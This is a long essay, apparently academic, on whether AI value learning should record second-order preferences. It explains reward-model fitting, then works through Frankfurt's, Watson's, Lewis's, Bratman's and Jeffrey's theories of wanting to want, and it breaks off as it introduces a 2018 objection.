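# Second-order preferences and meta-rankings as inputs for AI value learning

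## What value learning takes from people, and what it leaves out

Value learning uses what people choose, rate or say to infer what an artificial intelligence (AI) system should aim for. Most of its methods collect preferences between things, such as two answers or two films. But people also have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker may want a cigarette and wish that she did not want it. That wish is a second-order preference, and Harry Frankfurt, Richard Jeffrey and Amartya Sen each built a theory around such wishes in the 1970s. AI researchers have since proposed that systems that learn human values should record second-order preferences. To judge that proposal, we need to know what the ordinary methods already record.

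### Orderings, utility and choice

In everyday speech, "preference" can mean liking, favouring or choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) uses the word more narrowly, for a subjective comparative evaluation in which a particular person ranks X above Y. A preference ordering ranks a whole set of options from most to least preferred, with ties allowed. It must be complete, so that for any two options the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. It must also be transitive, so that someone who ranks a at least as high as b, and b at least as high as c, ranks a at least as high as c. Real people violate both conditions. A person's preferences may be incomplete, for example, because she cannot say whether losing the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, however long she thinks.

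If the conditions hold over a finite set of options, a utility function can represent the ordering by giving each option a number, with a larger number for a than for b exactly when the person prefers a to b. In the simplest version only the order matters, so 3, 2, 1 and 1000, 5, 0 represent the same preferences. Giving meaning to the gaps between the numbers takes more information than a ranking of the options. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, got that information from how people rank gambles, but neither kind of utility number measures pleasure.

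An observer can infer a person's preference ordering from their choices (revealed preference) or ask the person to report it (stated preference). In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson suggested defining preference by choice alone, without reference to mental states, but most economists declined to go that far. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) points out that people sometimes misreport what they want, that the phrasing of a question can shift their answers, and that people make choices with limited time and knowledge. Recommender systems, which select songs or clips for each user, rely heavily on behaviour. The paper reports that the builders of these systems have largely dropped users' ratings because ratings predicted behaviour less well. That is a good reason to drop ratings if the aim is to predict behaviour, but not if the aim is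 to find out what people value.

### Fitting a reward model

Developers of language models work with comparisons. The dominant method, according to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026), is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which annotators read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Engineers then fit a reward model, a learned function that scores outputs by predicting how much people will prefer them, and train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The labels may also come from experts, other AI systems or automatic checkers (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

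The usual way to fit the scores is the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 to rate playing strength, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, according to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Each option has a score r, and the probability that someone picks a over b depends on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_a - r_b))}$$

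With equal scores the probability is one half. As a pulls ahead it climbs towards 1 without getting there.

Suppose a woman picks short videos over sleep on 80 evenings out of 100. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make this record most likely. If p is the model's probability that she picks videos, the logarithm of the likelihood is 80 ln p + 20 ln(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.8. The gap between the two scores is then ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Only the gap affects the fit, so scores of 1.39 for videos and 0 for sleep fit exactly as well as 101.39 and 100. This method is logistic regression on score differences. For a language model, a neural network computes the score from the prompt and the answer, and engineers adjust the network to fit a large set of comparisons. The network can then score answers that no annotator has seen.

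The formula also assumes that the gaps between scores add up. If the same woman picks sleep over ironing 80% of the time, the gaps total 2.77, and the model predicts that she picks videos over ironing 16 times in 17, about 94%. Her actual choices might not match that prediction. Fang and colleagues give rock-paper-scissors as a simple example of circular preferences, which no set of scores can reproduce. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the fitting procedure then finds the nearest choice probabilities the formula can express.

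A gap of 1.39 also doesn't settle how strongly she prefers the videos. Much AI research assumes Boltzmann rationality, described in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), under which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × expected utility). Here β represents how reliably the person acts on her utilities. With two options this is Bradley–Terry again, with each score equal to β times a utility. A utility gap of 1.39 with β = 1 and a gap of 13.9 with β = 0.1 therefore produce the same 80 evenings. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved more generally in 2018 that behaviour alone cannot determine a person's preferences.

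### Two people, one record

Suppose two women, Maya and Ruth, have identical records: each picks videos over sleep on 80 evenings out of 100. Maya likes the videos, has thought about the habit, and is content to keep wanting them. Ruth wishes she did not want the videos, but most nights she still does, and she watches them.

The fitted model is the same for Maya and Ruth, with a gap of 1.39 in favour of videos. Data from more evenings would not distinguish them, because comparison data encode only the probability of preferring one option to another in a given context, as Pukdee and colleagues show, and Maya and Ruth share those probabilities. Testing would not expose the problem either. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, its calibration and the behaviour that results from using it. A model fitted to Maya passes on accuracy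 and calibration when tested on Ruth, and the resulting behaviour looks wrong only to somebody who already knows about Ruth's wish.

Even adding the wish to the model as an extra input would not help. The model learns to predict choices, and Ruth and Maya make the same choices, so the fitted model would give the wish no weight. For the wish to count, it has to change the system's objective.

The score matters more once a system acts on it. Shan and Shao give the usual training objective, which is to maximize expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose an evening assistant begins by suggesting videos and bed equally often. If the optimum with a penalty weight of 1 is to suggest videos 80% of the time, halving the weight raises the odds of videos from 4:1 to 16:1, or 94%. With no penalty, the assistant suggests videos every night. This may serve Maya fairly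 well, but it gives Ruth more of what she wishes she did not want.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, make the same criticism of preference data in general. When a person puts her career before relationships, the data look the same whether she did so out of ambition or because of social pressure, and a compulsive scroller looks like someone who simply wants to scroll.

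Choices give some evidence of whether people object to their own tastes, but that evidence can mislead. Defenders of revealed preference can argue that if we watch Ruth for longer, over more kinds of choice, she will buy a lockable box for her phone or delete the app on Sunday nights. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) notes that economists have models in which people choose among menus and commitments as well as among the things themselves. But Maya may buy the same box in the week before an exam without objecting to her tastes, and if Ruth has given up trying, she buys nothing. Asking them helps only if the question is the right one, since both women would answer "watch" on most nights if asked, "Would you rather watch or sleep tonight?"

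A first-order preference is a preference between things other than one's own preferences. Maya and Ruth, for example, both prefer videos to sleep. A second-order preference is a preference about which first-order preferences to have. Ruth, unlike Maya, would rather be someone who prefers sleep. Endorsement is a person's approval, on reflection, of a preference they have. Of the two, only Maya endorses her preference for videos. Another woman with the same record might never have thought about it, and her silence should not be counted as endorsement. Franklin and colleagues, who also use the word "meta-preference", give the example of people with racist or sexist instincts that they wish they did not have.

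### Conflict, belief and regret

Ruth's wish is easy to confuse with a conflict between two first-order preferences, because she has that conflict too. She wants to watch the videos and she wants to be rested on Tuesday. Many people, including Maya, have the same conflict. Kanwal and Tran describe how such conflicts can shift over time. People often plan to wait for a better reward while both rewards are distant, then switch to the immediate one as it comes close. A woman who prefers sleep at noon and videos at eleven at night has two first-order preferences at two times, and may have no view about which of them to have.

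Suppose Ruth's phone is locked in the box and she is sure to sleep, but she lies in bed still wanting to watch the videos. If this doesn't bother her, she wanted to be rid of the desire only because it kept her from sleeping. If it does, she objects to the desire itself. She had a second-order preference in both cases, but locking the phone away is enough to satisfy her only in the first.

The word "preference" adds to the confusion because it can mean a disposition to choose, a liking, or an all-things-considered judgement, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe. Ruth may well "really" prefer sleep, in the sense that she judges it better but doesn't choose accordingly. That judgement is still a first-order preference, since it ranks sleep against videos, and it leaves out her wish to be rid of the craving.

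Believing that something is bad for you is also different from having a second-order preference against wanting it, because the belief concerns a fact and the preference is an evaluation. Maya may accept every finding about short sleep and still be content with it, as many people are with wine. Conversely, a man may think gossip shows are harmless but wish he did not love them, because the taste embarrasses him. A system that inferred second-order preferences from beliefs about health would get both people wrong, and in Maya's case it would also be paternalistic.

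A person's prediction of regret is about how she will feel later, so it doesn't establish whether she approves of her preference now. Maya may correctly predict that she will be angry with herself at seven tomorrow morning, and still approve of her preference when she thinks it over at lunch. Ruth may predict no regret at all. Kanwal and Tran review experiments in which people who had made a choice came to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. So Ruth could reasonably expect to be at peace with the videos in a year, and that prospect might be one of the things she dislikes about them.

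### How far the omission reaches

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024. It found that 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for values, 79% neither defined nor described values, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation. The sample leans towards this result because it was drawn from papers that cite four founding works on training models with human feedback, and such training maximises a score by design, but these are still the methods that developers use.

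Written criteria have recently joined comparisons as a source of reward. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the two as now the dominant forms of supervision where no automatic check exists. A rubric lists criteria, and the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's scores on them. The criteria can include one such as "supports habits that the user endorses", so a rubric can account for Ruth's wish, but only if somebody has found out what it is.

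There are good reasons to use comparisons. Yang and colleagues had practising lawyers judge AI-written legal work by pairwise comparison and by rubric. The comparisons recovered the intended order of quality with a mean rank correlation of 0.908, against 0.150 for rubrics, and took less than half the time. However, the researchers had set that order themselves by prompting for three levels of quality, and they tested only judgments of documents, where a lawyer has no craving for the worse option. Comparisons work best when people choose what they approve of, so they are less suited to Ruth, whose choices conflict with what she approves of.

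Recording Ruth's wish would not be enough. Edelman and colleagues count preferences over preferences among several attempts to repair preference data, and object that every such repair relies on an outside judgement, for instance about which conditions distort a choice. The objection is weaker here than elsewhere because Ruth herself judges her wanting, but it applies again when a system has to weigh that judgement against the wanting. Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order preference, and no record of choices shows how to weigh one against the other.

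Whether second-order preferences are useful for value learning depends on three questions. The first is what a system would learn from Ruth, which could be that she disowns one craving or how she ranks entire preference orderings. The second is how anyone could elicit this information, since the usual records and questions miss it. The third is whether her second-order preferences are stable enough to use. They may change with the wording of the question, the time of day, or the influence of the AI system itself. They may also need third-order preferences to justify them, which would in turn need fourth-order ones.

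## Frankfurt's second-order desires and the regress objection, from 1971

The best-known theory of wishes like Ruth's comes from Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Watson reprinted that paper in *Free Will* (1982) next to his own *Free Agency* (1975), which contains an objection that Frankfurt was still answering in 1992. Frankfurt wanted to know what distinguishes persons from other creatures. Animals have desires too, and some appear to deliberate, but he thought only people care which of their desires they act on.

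### Desire, will and volition

Frankfurt defines a first-order desire as a desire to do or not to do something. He applies the term broadly, so someone can want to leave her job even if the thought stirs no feeling in her, she believes she wants to stay, or she wants other things much more. We can therefore infer very little about what she will do from the fact that she has the desire.

Ruth's will is the desire that moves her all the way to action, or would move her if she acted. On the 80 evenings when she watches videos, her will is the desire to watch, even if she firmly intended at six o'clock to go to bed early, because she can act on a stronger desire despite her intention.

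A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. Frankfurt uses the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be one's will. He writes about desires, while economists write about preferences, but a second-order volition involves a comparison because it favours one desire over its rivals as the one to act on. Such volitions need not be wise or moral. Frankfurt allows that people form them capriciously, and says they express evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences.

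Frankfurt uses the example of a doctor who treats drug addicts to show that a person can have a second-order desire without a second-order volition. The doctor thinks he would help his patients more if he knew what their craving was like, so he wants to have it too. He wants to be really inclined, to some extent, to take the drug, so imitating the sensations would not be enough. But he does not want to take it, so giving him the drug would satisfy nothing he now wants, and he may sensibly arrange things so that he can't take it.

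This doctor would like to want the drug, but he would not like to act on that desire. An interviewer who asked only whether he would like to want the drug would classify him as a willing addict, and a system that relied on that classification might offer him the drug.

People can object to acting on a desire without objecting to the desire itself. The philosopher Greenspan, a former smoker, recalls being conflicted only about the smoking and its ill effects. Dropping the habit but keeping the craving would have been good enough, if it had been just as easy. If Ruth feels the same way about her videos, the locked box is enough for her. An interviewer who asks only "Do you wish you didn't want this?" can't tell whether someone objects to the desire or only to acting on it, because people use that wording for both complaints.

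### Three addicts

Frankfurt's three addicts have the same physiological addiction, and all of them take the drug. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to resist it, but always fails. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he has a second-order volition that the desire to refrain should determine what he does. He can therefore meaningfully say that the force that moves him to take the drug is not his own. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to renew his craving if it began to fade. The wanton addict has no second-order volitions. He may have conflicting desires about the drug, and he may plan cleverly to get it, but he does not care which of his desires determines what he does.

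| Person | Wants to have the craving? | Wants it to decide what they do? | Acts on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Yes | No | No |
| Greenspan, as a smoker | Doesn't mind | No | Yes |
| Unwilling addict | No | No | Yes |
| Willing addict | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wanton addict | No view | No view | Yes |

A record of behaviour contains only the last column, so it can't distinguish between the three addicts and the smoker. The wanton is the hardest of the four to interview. Frankfurt warns against calling him neutral, because that would suggest he had compared his desires and found them equally acceptable. A questionnaire would wrongly record a second-order preference if it forced a choice, or indifference if it allowed ties. It needs an option for people who have never considered the matter, though even then the interview may prompt him to consider it.

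Frankfurt's theory leaves much open for anyone who wants to use it to help people, as the willing addict shows. The addict fully endorses his desire for the drug. Frankfurt says that he takes it freely, because he acts on the desire he wants to act on, but that his will is not free, because the addiction would have moved him whatever he wanted. Whether someone should supply him with the drug because of that endorsement is a separate question, which Frankfurt did not need to answer because he was writing about freedom and responsibility.

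Some writers use "second-order volition" more strictly than Frankfurt does. Stump (1988), in *Sanctification, Hardening of the Heart, and Frankfurt's Concept of Free Will*, reserves it for a second-order desire that succeeds in making the favoured desire the person's will. In that sense, the unwilling addict has no second-order volition. Frankfurt's usage suits elicitation better, because an interviewer can ask about a volition in his sense before anyone knows what the person will do.

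### Watson's objection

When Ruth is torn between videos and sleep, Frankfurt would say that she sides with sleep by forming a volition that her desire for sleep should win. Watson asks why this volition should count as *her* side, since it is another desire, and adding it to the conflict gives none of her desires a special place. Ruth could even be a wanton about her second-order desires, if she had several and didn't care which prevailed.

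Second-order desires can conflict. Stump takes Verkhovensky from Dostoevsky's *The Possessed* as an example. She supposes that he wants to want to gamble, because gambling will make his friends like him, but also wants to be rid of that desire, because losing it will win Mrs Stavrogin's admiration. Frankfurt had foreseen such conflicts, and thought that a person who couldn't settle one was in danger of having no second-order volition. But if the person does settle it, it must have been settled by something other than the order of the desires, because both are second-order.

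Watson also thinks that Frankfurt gets the order of practical thought wrong, because people usually begin by asking what is most worth doing rather than by surveying their desires and choosing one to be moved by. If Ruth concludes at ten o'clock that sleep is worth more than another hour of videos, her reasons for sleeping are also reasons to want her desire for sleep to move her to act. Her second-order volition then follows from a first-order judgement and gets whatever authority it has from that judgement.

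This seems right about Ruth on most evenings. It fits less well with the man who thinks gossip shows are harmless but wishes he didn't love them, because he objects to his taste rather than to any course of action. He is not a counterexample, since Watson says only that evaluations are *generally* first-order, but his case is a reason to keep asking people about their desires as well as their options.

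The objection is serious for value learning, because a designer might wrongly assume that a second-order preference outranks a first-order one just by being about it. A restaurant critic's opinion is about the chef's cooking, but the chef may still know better. The philosopher Donald Bruckner later made a fuller case against letting second-order preferences override first-order ones.

### A third level, and an implanted wish

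According to the regress objection, Frankfurt's theory can't be repaired by saying that Ruth's wish has authority because she wants to have it. That want is of the third order, and Watson's question applies to it too. If it needs the backing of a fourth-order want, which needs a fifth, and so on, the series never reaches anything that could back the rest.

Stump gives a believable example of a third-order desire. A man's Southern Baptist upbringing leaves him with a desire to avoid alcohol and a desire to have that desire. Later he gives up the religion and joins a sailing club that serves beer after races. He now wants to drink, partly for the company and partly because he has come to like beer. He still feels guilty when he does, and notices that part of him still wishes he wanted to abstain. He would like to be rid of this wish, since he no longer holds the beliefs behind it.

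An interviewer who stopped at the second level would record that he wishes he didn't want beer. An assistant that deferred to second-order preferences would then steer him towards lemonade, following a part of his upbringing that he has rejected. His guilt might look just like Ruth's. To tell them apart, the interviewer has to ask each of them what they think of the wish itself, and she then needs a reason to trust that answer more than the previous one.

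A wish can also come from somebody else. Suppose a manipulator gives Maya, overnight, the wish not to want her videos, so that by morning her desires match Ruth's at both levels. If only the structure of a person's desires mattered, we would have as much reason to respect Maya's wish as Ruth's, and most people would say that we don't. Stump reports that one of the most common criticisms of Frankfurt is that someone whose higher-order volitions come directly from a manipulator seems as much a puppet as someone whose first-order desires do. Watson raises the worry about indoctrination, asking whether the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel of a conditioned and contented society, might have effective second-order volitions.

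Frankfurt accepted the consequence, at least about responsibility. He thought that if someone deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict, both of them may be fully responsible for his taking the drug, just as two people who flick separate switches at the same moment may each be fully responsible for a light going on. Even if he is right about blame, a friend who wants to help Maya still needs to know whether to go by her new wish.

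Stump denies that such an implant is possible. In Stump's revised theory, a second-order volition has to come from the person's own reasoning about her desires. If the manipulator controls all Maya's thoughts, she is a puppet and no longer a person. If he inserts only occasional thoughts, her own intellect will accept or reject them, and any resulting volition is hers. This reply works quite well against a neuroscientist with an electrode, but it does little about the conditioning in Huxley's novel, which supplies the standards by which people accept or reject everything else.

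Other philosophers look at how the person acquired the desire. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) calls this the procedural approach and attributes it to Gerald Dworkin, John Christman and Alfred Mele. Christman asks whether the person would have resisted the process that gave her the desire if she had attended to it. Maya presumably would have. A child would not have if the same process had taught her to welcome it, so the test works best on people who could already think for themselves when the process began.

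### Two regresses

The regress objection combines two problems. The authority regress concerns what gives any level of preference the authority to represent the person. The level regress concerns how many levels of preference a person has or would need. The two are easy to confuse, and a reply that stops one may not stop the other.

Write A<sub>n</sub> for "the person's preference at level n has authority" and E<sub>n+1</sub> for "she has a preference at level n + 1 that endorses it". The rule that generates the objection is then:

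$$A_n \iff E_{n+1} \text{ and } A_{n+1}$$

If Ruth has exactly three levels of desire, nothing endorses the third, so by the rule it has no authority, and neither do the two below it. If she has infinitely many levels, each endorsing the one below, the rule is satisfied whether all of them have authority or none do. So no number of levels, finite or infinite, is enough to establish that Ruth's wish has authority. Showing that people run out of levels makes the problem worse, if anything, because the rule guarantees that no level in a finite stack has authority. The solution is to reject the rule and find a source of authority other than endorsement from a higher level.

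Frankfurt thought there was no theoretical limit to the number of levels. Only common sense and "a saving fatigue" stop a person from refusing to identify with any desire until she has formed another one about it. Stump argues that the limit is two or three. She says that a person who asks herself whether she wants her second-order volition can only reconsider the reasoning that produced it, which was about whether the thing she wants is good. Whether she reaffirms that reasoning or changes her mind, she doesn't need a new level. The lapsed Baptist has a third level only because desires can lag behind reasoning, as fear can outlast a danger we know is over. If he returned to his faith, he would drop his third-order volition because he no longer needed it, rather than form a fourth-order volition against it.

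The argument assumes that a desire is good to have exactly when its object is good. This is plausible for desires we mean to act on, but the doctor's case shows that it isn't true of all desires. He thinks the craving is worth having and the drug isn't worth taking. He might also dislike his own eagerness to feel the craving because he sees it as a kind of showing off. That would be a third-order preference, and no view about drugs would settle it. Most people may have only about two or three levels, but Stump hasn't proved that they can't have more. AI researchers later tried to handle many levels numerically instead of arguing about where they end.

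### Frankfurt's replies: commitment, wholeheartedness, satisfaction

Frankfurt had already answered the regress objection in 1971. His example is a man who wants, without reservation or conflict, to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. If asked whether he wants to want this, the man can properly insist that the question doesn't arise, because his commitment is decisive and "resounds" through all the higher levels. Frankfurt thought it unimportant whether we say that the commitment implies endless further desires that confirm it or that it makes all further questions pointless.

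This stops the level regress, because the man needs no third-order desire to be committed. But Watson argued that it does not explain authority. If a decisive commitment is just a refusal to consider further levels, it is arbitrary. If it is more than that, the authority comes from the commitment itself, and people can commit themselves directly to courses of action without second-order desires. Either way, a firm commitment is not evidence of being right, since the Baptist may have been without reservations about alcohol at sixteen.

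Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, traces Frankfurt's two later attempts to answer the regress objection. In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), Frankfurt admitted that his talk of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure" and compared it to checking arithmetic. A woman adds up a column of figures twice and gets 417 both times. She could keep checking forever, but stopping is not arbitrary, because her results agree and she expects further checks to agree too. Similarly, a person who has considered her desires, finds no conflict about which of them she wants to act on, and expects none to appear can decide to stop there, and that decision makes the desire fully her own.

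This is clearly a better answer to the level regress because it gives Ruth a reason for stopping where she does. But the comparison with arithmetic doesn't carry over to the question of authority. Repeated agreement is evidence in arithmetic because a column of numbers has a correct total whether or not anyone adds it up. If there is also a fact about which desires are worth acting on, then Ruth's judgement of that fact is what matters, and Watson was right. If there isn't, agreement between her levels shows only that she is consistent, and a thoroughly indoctrinated person may be consistent too.

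Another danger is that people may become wholehearted by hiding things from themselves. Peeters draws on David Velleman, who compared Frankfurt's advice with the history of Freud's patient the Rat Man. The Rat Man both loved and hated his father, but he acknowledged the love and repressed the hatred. Velleman suggests that trying to cut himself off from the hatred made him ill. Frankfurt answered that repression drives a desire out of consciousness, whereas a person can reject a desire while fully aware of it. That is a fair reply, but an interviewer may find it hard to tell repression from rejection. Peeters imagines a student who envies a classmate's higher grade and sides with his desire to congratulate him, mainly so that he won't look like a bad loser to others or to himself. The desire he says he wants to act on may reflect how he wants to be seen.

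A desire that someone sincerely rejects is still part of him. Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, describes a husband who has no doubt that his wife's feelings matter but never thinks of them spontaneously, so he has to remind himself to consider them before he makes plans. She could appreciate the effort and still reasonably wish that he didn't need it. Scanlon also observes that Frankfurt's interest moved over the years from the question of which desires we can hold a person responsible for to wholeheartedness as an ideal of psychic health. Wholeheartedness may be a good thing to want for Ruth, but it doesn't help us decide what she should be wholehearted about.

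Frankfurt's third reply, in *The Faintest Passion* (1992), replaces the decision with satisfaction. A person identifies with a desire if she is satisfied with it, and satisfaction is "a state of the entire psychic system" in which she has no tendency to change her condition. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) glosses this as having no aversion, at some still higher level, to the higher-order desire in question. This is the most effective of Frankfurt's three replies to the level regress, because the absence of an aversion isn't a further desire that would itself need endorsement.

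Appealing to satisfaction helps with the regress but weakens the account's claim to authority, because people can stop wanting to change for bad reasons, such as exhaustion, low spirits or a sedative. Frankfurt tried to exclude some of these by requiring that the lack of restlessness come from the person's appreciation of her own condition. But somebody can appreciate her condition accurately and be content with it because she has given up hope of anything better. Peeters objects that satisfaction is too weak a test and fits poorly with Frankfurt's own view of persons as active. Taylor, in *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, goes further and holds that the analysis fails because it rests on the person's attitudes towards her desires.

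Satisfaction is also hard to measure. Maya's silence about her videos wouldn't establish that she is satisfied, and asking her directly may disturb her satisfaction.

### Values, valuing and policies

Watson proposed dropping the hierarchy and distinguishing desires by their source. Some come from a judgement that a thing is good. Others, such as cravings, rages and fears, arise regardless of what the person judges to be good. For example, a squash player suffering a humiliating defeat wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face, though he sees no value in doing so, not even a small value outweighed by other considerations. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would say define a good and defensible life if she were calm and not deceiving herself. She acts unfreely when something else moves her to act against these values.

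The level regress doesn't begin here, because the judgment that sleep is worth more than videos is first-order. Watson also answers the authority regress. A person can reject any one of her values, but only from the standpoint of others she keeps. If she rejected all of them, she would have no standpoint of her own left. So her values need no endorsement from outside to count as hers.

The cool moment is hard to find, as Watson admits, because a strong desire can colour what a person sincerely says is worthwhile for as long as the desire lasts. Some of what sounds like a value is also habit, as when a man still feels that divorce is wicked after he has stopped seeing any reason to think so. A worse difficulty is that a manipulator who can implant a wish can also implant a value. Watson says that a theory like Frankfurt's can't cope with indoctrination, and adds in a footnote that the point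 applies equally to *Free Agency*.

Second-order preferences are still useful under Watson's theory. He points out that many people value eating partly because they get hungry, and would think it a loss if a tasteless capsule fed them and took the hunger away. They value having the appetite as well as satisfying it. A system that learned only which meals people choose, or only that they value nourishment, would miss this. Asking people whether they would want to stop being hungry would reveal it.

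David Lewis, by contrast, uses second-order desire to define valuing. In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), he proposes that to value a thing is to desire to desire it, and that our values are exactly the things we would tend to value under ideal conditions, meaning the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with them. He thinks valuing must be some kind of desire, since it is no accident that people tend to pursue what they value. But it can't be plain desire, because an addict may desire his high without valuing it. On Lewis's account, the addict values an ordinary, sober state of mind, because that is what he desires to desire.

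The definition gives odd results for two of the earlier cases. The doctor desires to desire the drug, so he would count as valuing it. A defender can exclude him by restricting the definition to desires that a person wants for their own sake, since the doctor wants the craving for the sake of his patients. The lapsed Baptist is harder to exclude. He desires to desire abstinence, so he would count as valuing it, although he has rejected every reason he once had for it. Under the ideal conditions, in which he imagines both lives fully and vividly, his leftover wish might disappear. Abstinence would then not be one of his values, even though he now values it.

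Lewis stops the regress of levels by defining valuing as second-order desire, whether or not a person also has higher-order desires. The definition doesn't stop the regress of authority, since Watson can still ask why second-order desires, rather than first- or third-order ones, should count as valuing. Whatever authority the account has comes mostly from its ideal conditions, which require information and imagination. In practice, this means letting people get to know the alternatives well before recording what they wish they wanted, because a woman who has not slept properly for years, for example, may not know what she would be wishing for.

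Michael Bratman's reply starts from the fact that people make plans. Once a person intends to visit a friend in March, she can stop deliberating and book the train. Policies are general intentions, and some of them concern the person's own desires. Ruth might adopt the policy of not treating her craving for videos as a reason to stay up on work nights. In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), Bratman argues that such policies represent a person's own standpoint because they connect her earlier and later decisions, which helps make her the same agent over time.

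Bratman's account replaces the rule that generated the authority regress, because a policy gets its authority from its role in a person's life and not from a further policy that endorses it. The account also stops the level regress. Bratman adds only that she must be satisfied with the policy, in roughly Frankfurt's sense, meaning that no other policy of hers challenges it. Policies also give an interviewer something more stable to ask about than wishes, which may come and go within an evening. A person can usually say whether she has a policy, when she adopted it and how she handles exceptions.

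But a person can keep following a policy after they stop believing in the reasons for it. If the Baptist had kept a rule against drinking, he might have planned his weekends around it for years after he stopped believing in it, and it need not have conflicted with any of his other rules. And if Maya's manipulator gives her a policy instead of a wish, it will connect what she does on Monday with what she does on Friday as well as a policy she had worked out for herself.

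## Jeffrey's preferences among preferences, from 1974

A year before Watson published his objection, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey restated Frankfurt's idea in decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice. His paper *Preference among Preferences* (1974) concerns a heavy smoker who prefers smoking to abstaining but would prefer to prefer abstaining. A theory he had published nine years earlier let him show that she isn't contradicting herself, though she sounds as if she is.

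### Preferences between propositions

In *Frameworks for preference* (1974), Jeffrey compares accounts of what sort of things p and q are when someone prefers p to q. For the statistician Leonard Savage, they were functions that assign a consequence to each state of nature. Smoking, for example, is a function that assigns a long and pleasant life if the smoker's lungs turn out to be tough, and a shorter one if they don't. A theorist could include the smoker's tastes in the consequences, but the smoker's ranking of the functions is not itself one of the things she ranks.

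In the theory of Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, people rank propositions instead. A proposition is roughly a set of possible states of nature, and they count the person as part of nature, so "I smoke tonight" and "I prefer smoking to abstaining" are propositions just as "It rains tomorrow" is. A smoker can therefore rank her own preference against other propositions without any addition to the theory.

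All Jeffrey had to add was some notation. He writes "Pref" between two sentences to make a longer sentence, much as logicians write an arrow for "implies", a comparison that Moutafakis (1987), in *Richard C. Jeffrey's Logic of First and Higher-Order Preferences*, traces to C. I. Lewis's symbol for strict implication. With S for "I smoke" and A for "I abstain", the smoker's two preferences are:

$$S \text{ Pref } A$$

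$$(A \text{ Pref } S) \text{ Pref } (S \text{ Pref } A)$$

She would contradict herself if she held both S Pref A and A Pref S. She holds only S Pref A and wishes she held A Pref S instead.

The notation allows further nesting. Describing a lapsed Baptist who wants to be rid of his wish to want abstinence takes one more pair of brackets. But the extra brackets give a sentence no special standing, a point Watson should have welcomed. Every sentence goes into the same ranking, and one with three "Prefs" in it may rank below one about smoking a cigarette.

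The ranking can also have gaps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most decision theorists follow Jeffrey in requiring only that a person *could* fill the gaps without breaking rules such as transitivity. So Frankfurt's wanton, who has never compared his desires, isn't irrational just because he has no second-order preferences.

### A consistent smoker

Jeffrey gives each proposition a desirability, D, which measures how much the person would welcome its being true. In his chapter *Decision*, he describes preference as conditional expected utility, so D(X) is the utility she expects if X is true. Let P stand for her probabilities. If X and Y can't both be true, the desirability of "X or Y" is a weighted average:

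$$D(X \text{ or } Y) = \frac{P(X)\,D(X) + P(Y)\,D(Y)}{P(X) + P(Y)}$$

Suppose the smoker thinks that this evening could go in three ways, with these illustrative numbers:

| Situation | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| She prefers smoking, and smokes | 0.7 | 5 |
| She prefers smoking, but abstains | 0.2 | 0 |
| She prefers abstaining, and abstains | 0.1 | 9 |

"I abstain" is true in the last two situations, so its desirability is (0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 9)/0.3 = 3. "I prefer smoking" is true in the first two, so its desirability is (0.7 × 5 + 0.2 × 0)/0.9, or about 3.9. From best to worst, the four propositions are "I prefer abstaining" (9), "I smoke" (5), "I prefer smoking" (3.9) and "I abstain" (3). She prefers smoking to abstaining, but she would rather have a preference for abstaining than a preference for smoking. One set of probabilities and desirabilities produces the whole ranking,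 so these preferences are consistent.

It is also easy to understand. For this woman, an evening without cigarettes will probably be a miserable one spent craving them. An evening without the craving would be best of all, but at eleven o'clock she can't choose that the way she can choose to light up. In *Frameworks for preference*, Jeffrey requires only that a person's choice rank among the highest of what she takes to be her *options*. This woman smokes because smoking ranks higher than her only other option.

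*An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (2021) lists Jeffrey's example under akrasia, or weakness of will. But with the numbers above, the smoker isn't weak-willed, because she does what she thinks best given a craving she would rather not have.

The formula requires her to have some doubt about her own preferences. If she were certain that she preferred smoking, "I prefer abstaining" would have probability zero, and the formula would not assign it a desirability. Any probability above zero is enough.

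### Must a rational person prefer her own preferences?

Alejandro Pérez Carballo argued in *Noûs* in 2018 that Jeffrey's way of modelling such people doesn't work. From assumptions he considers plausible, he deduces that a minimally rational agent must prefer the first-order preferences she actually has. If he is right, Jeffrey's smoker is not minimally rational, and neither is anyone else whose second-order preferences oppose her first-order ones.

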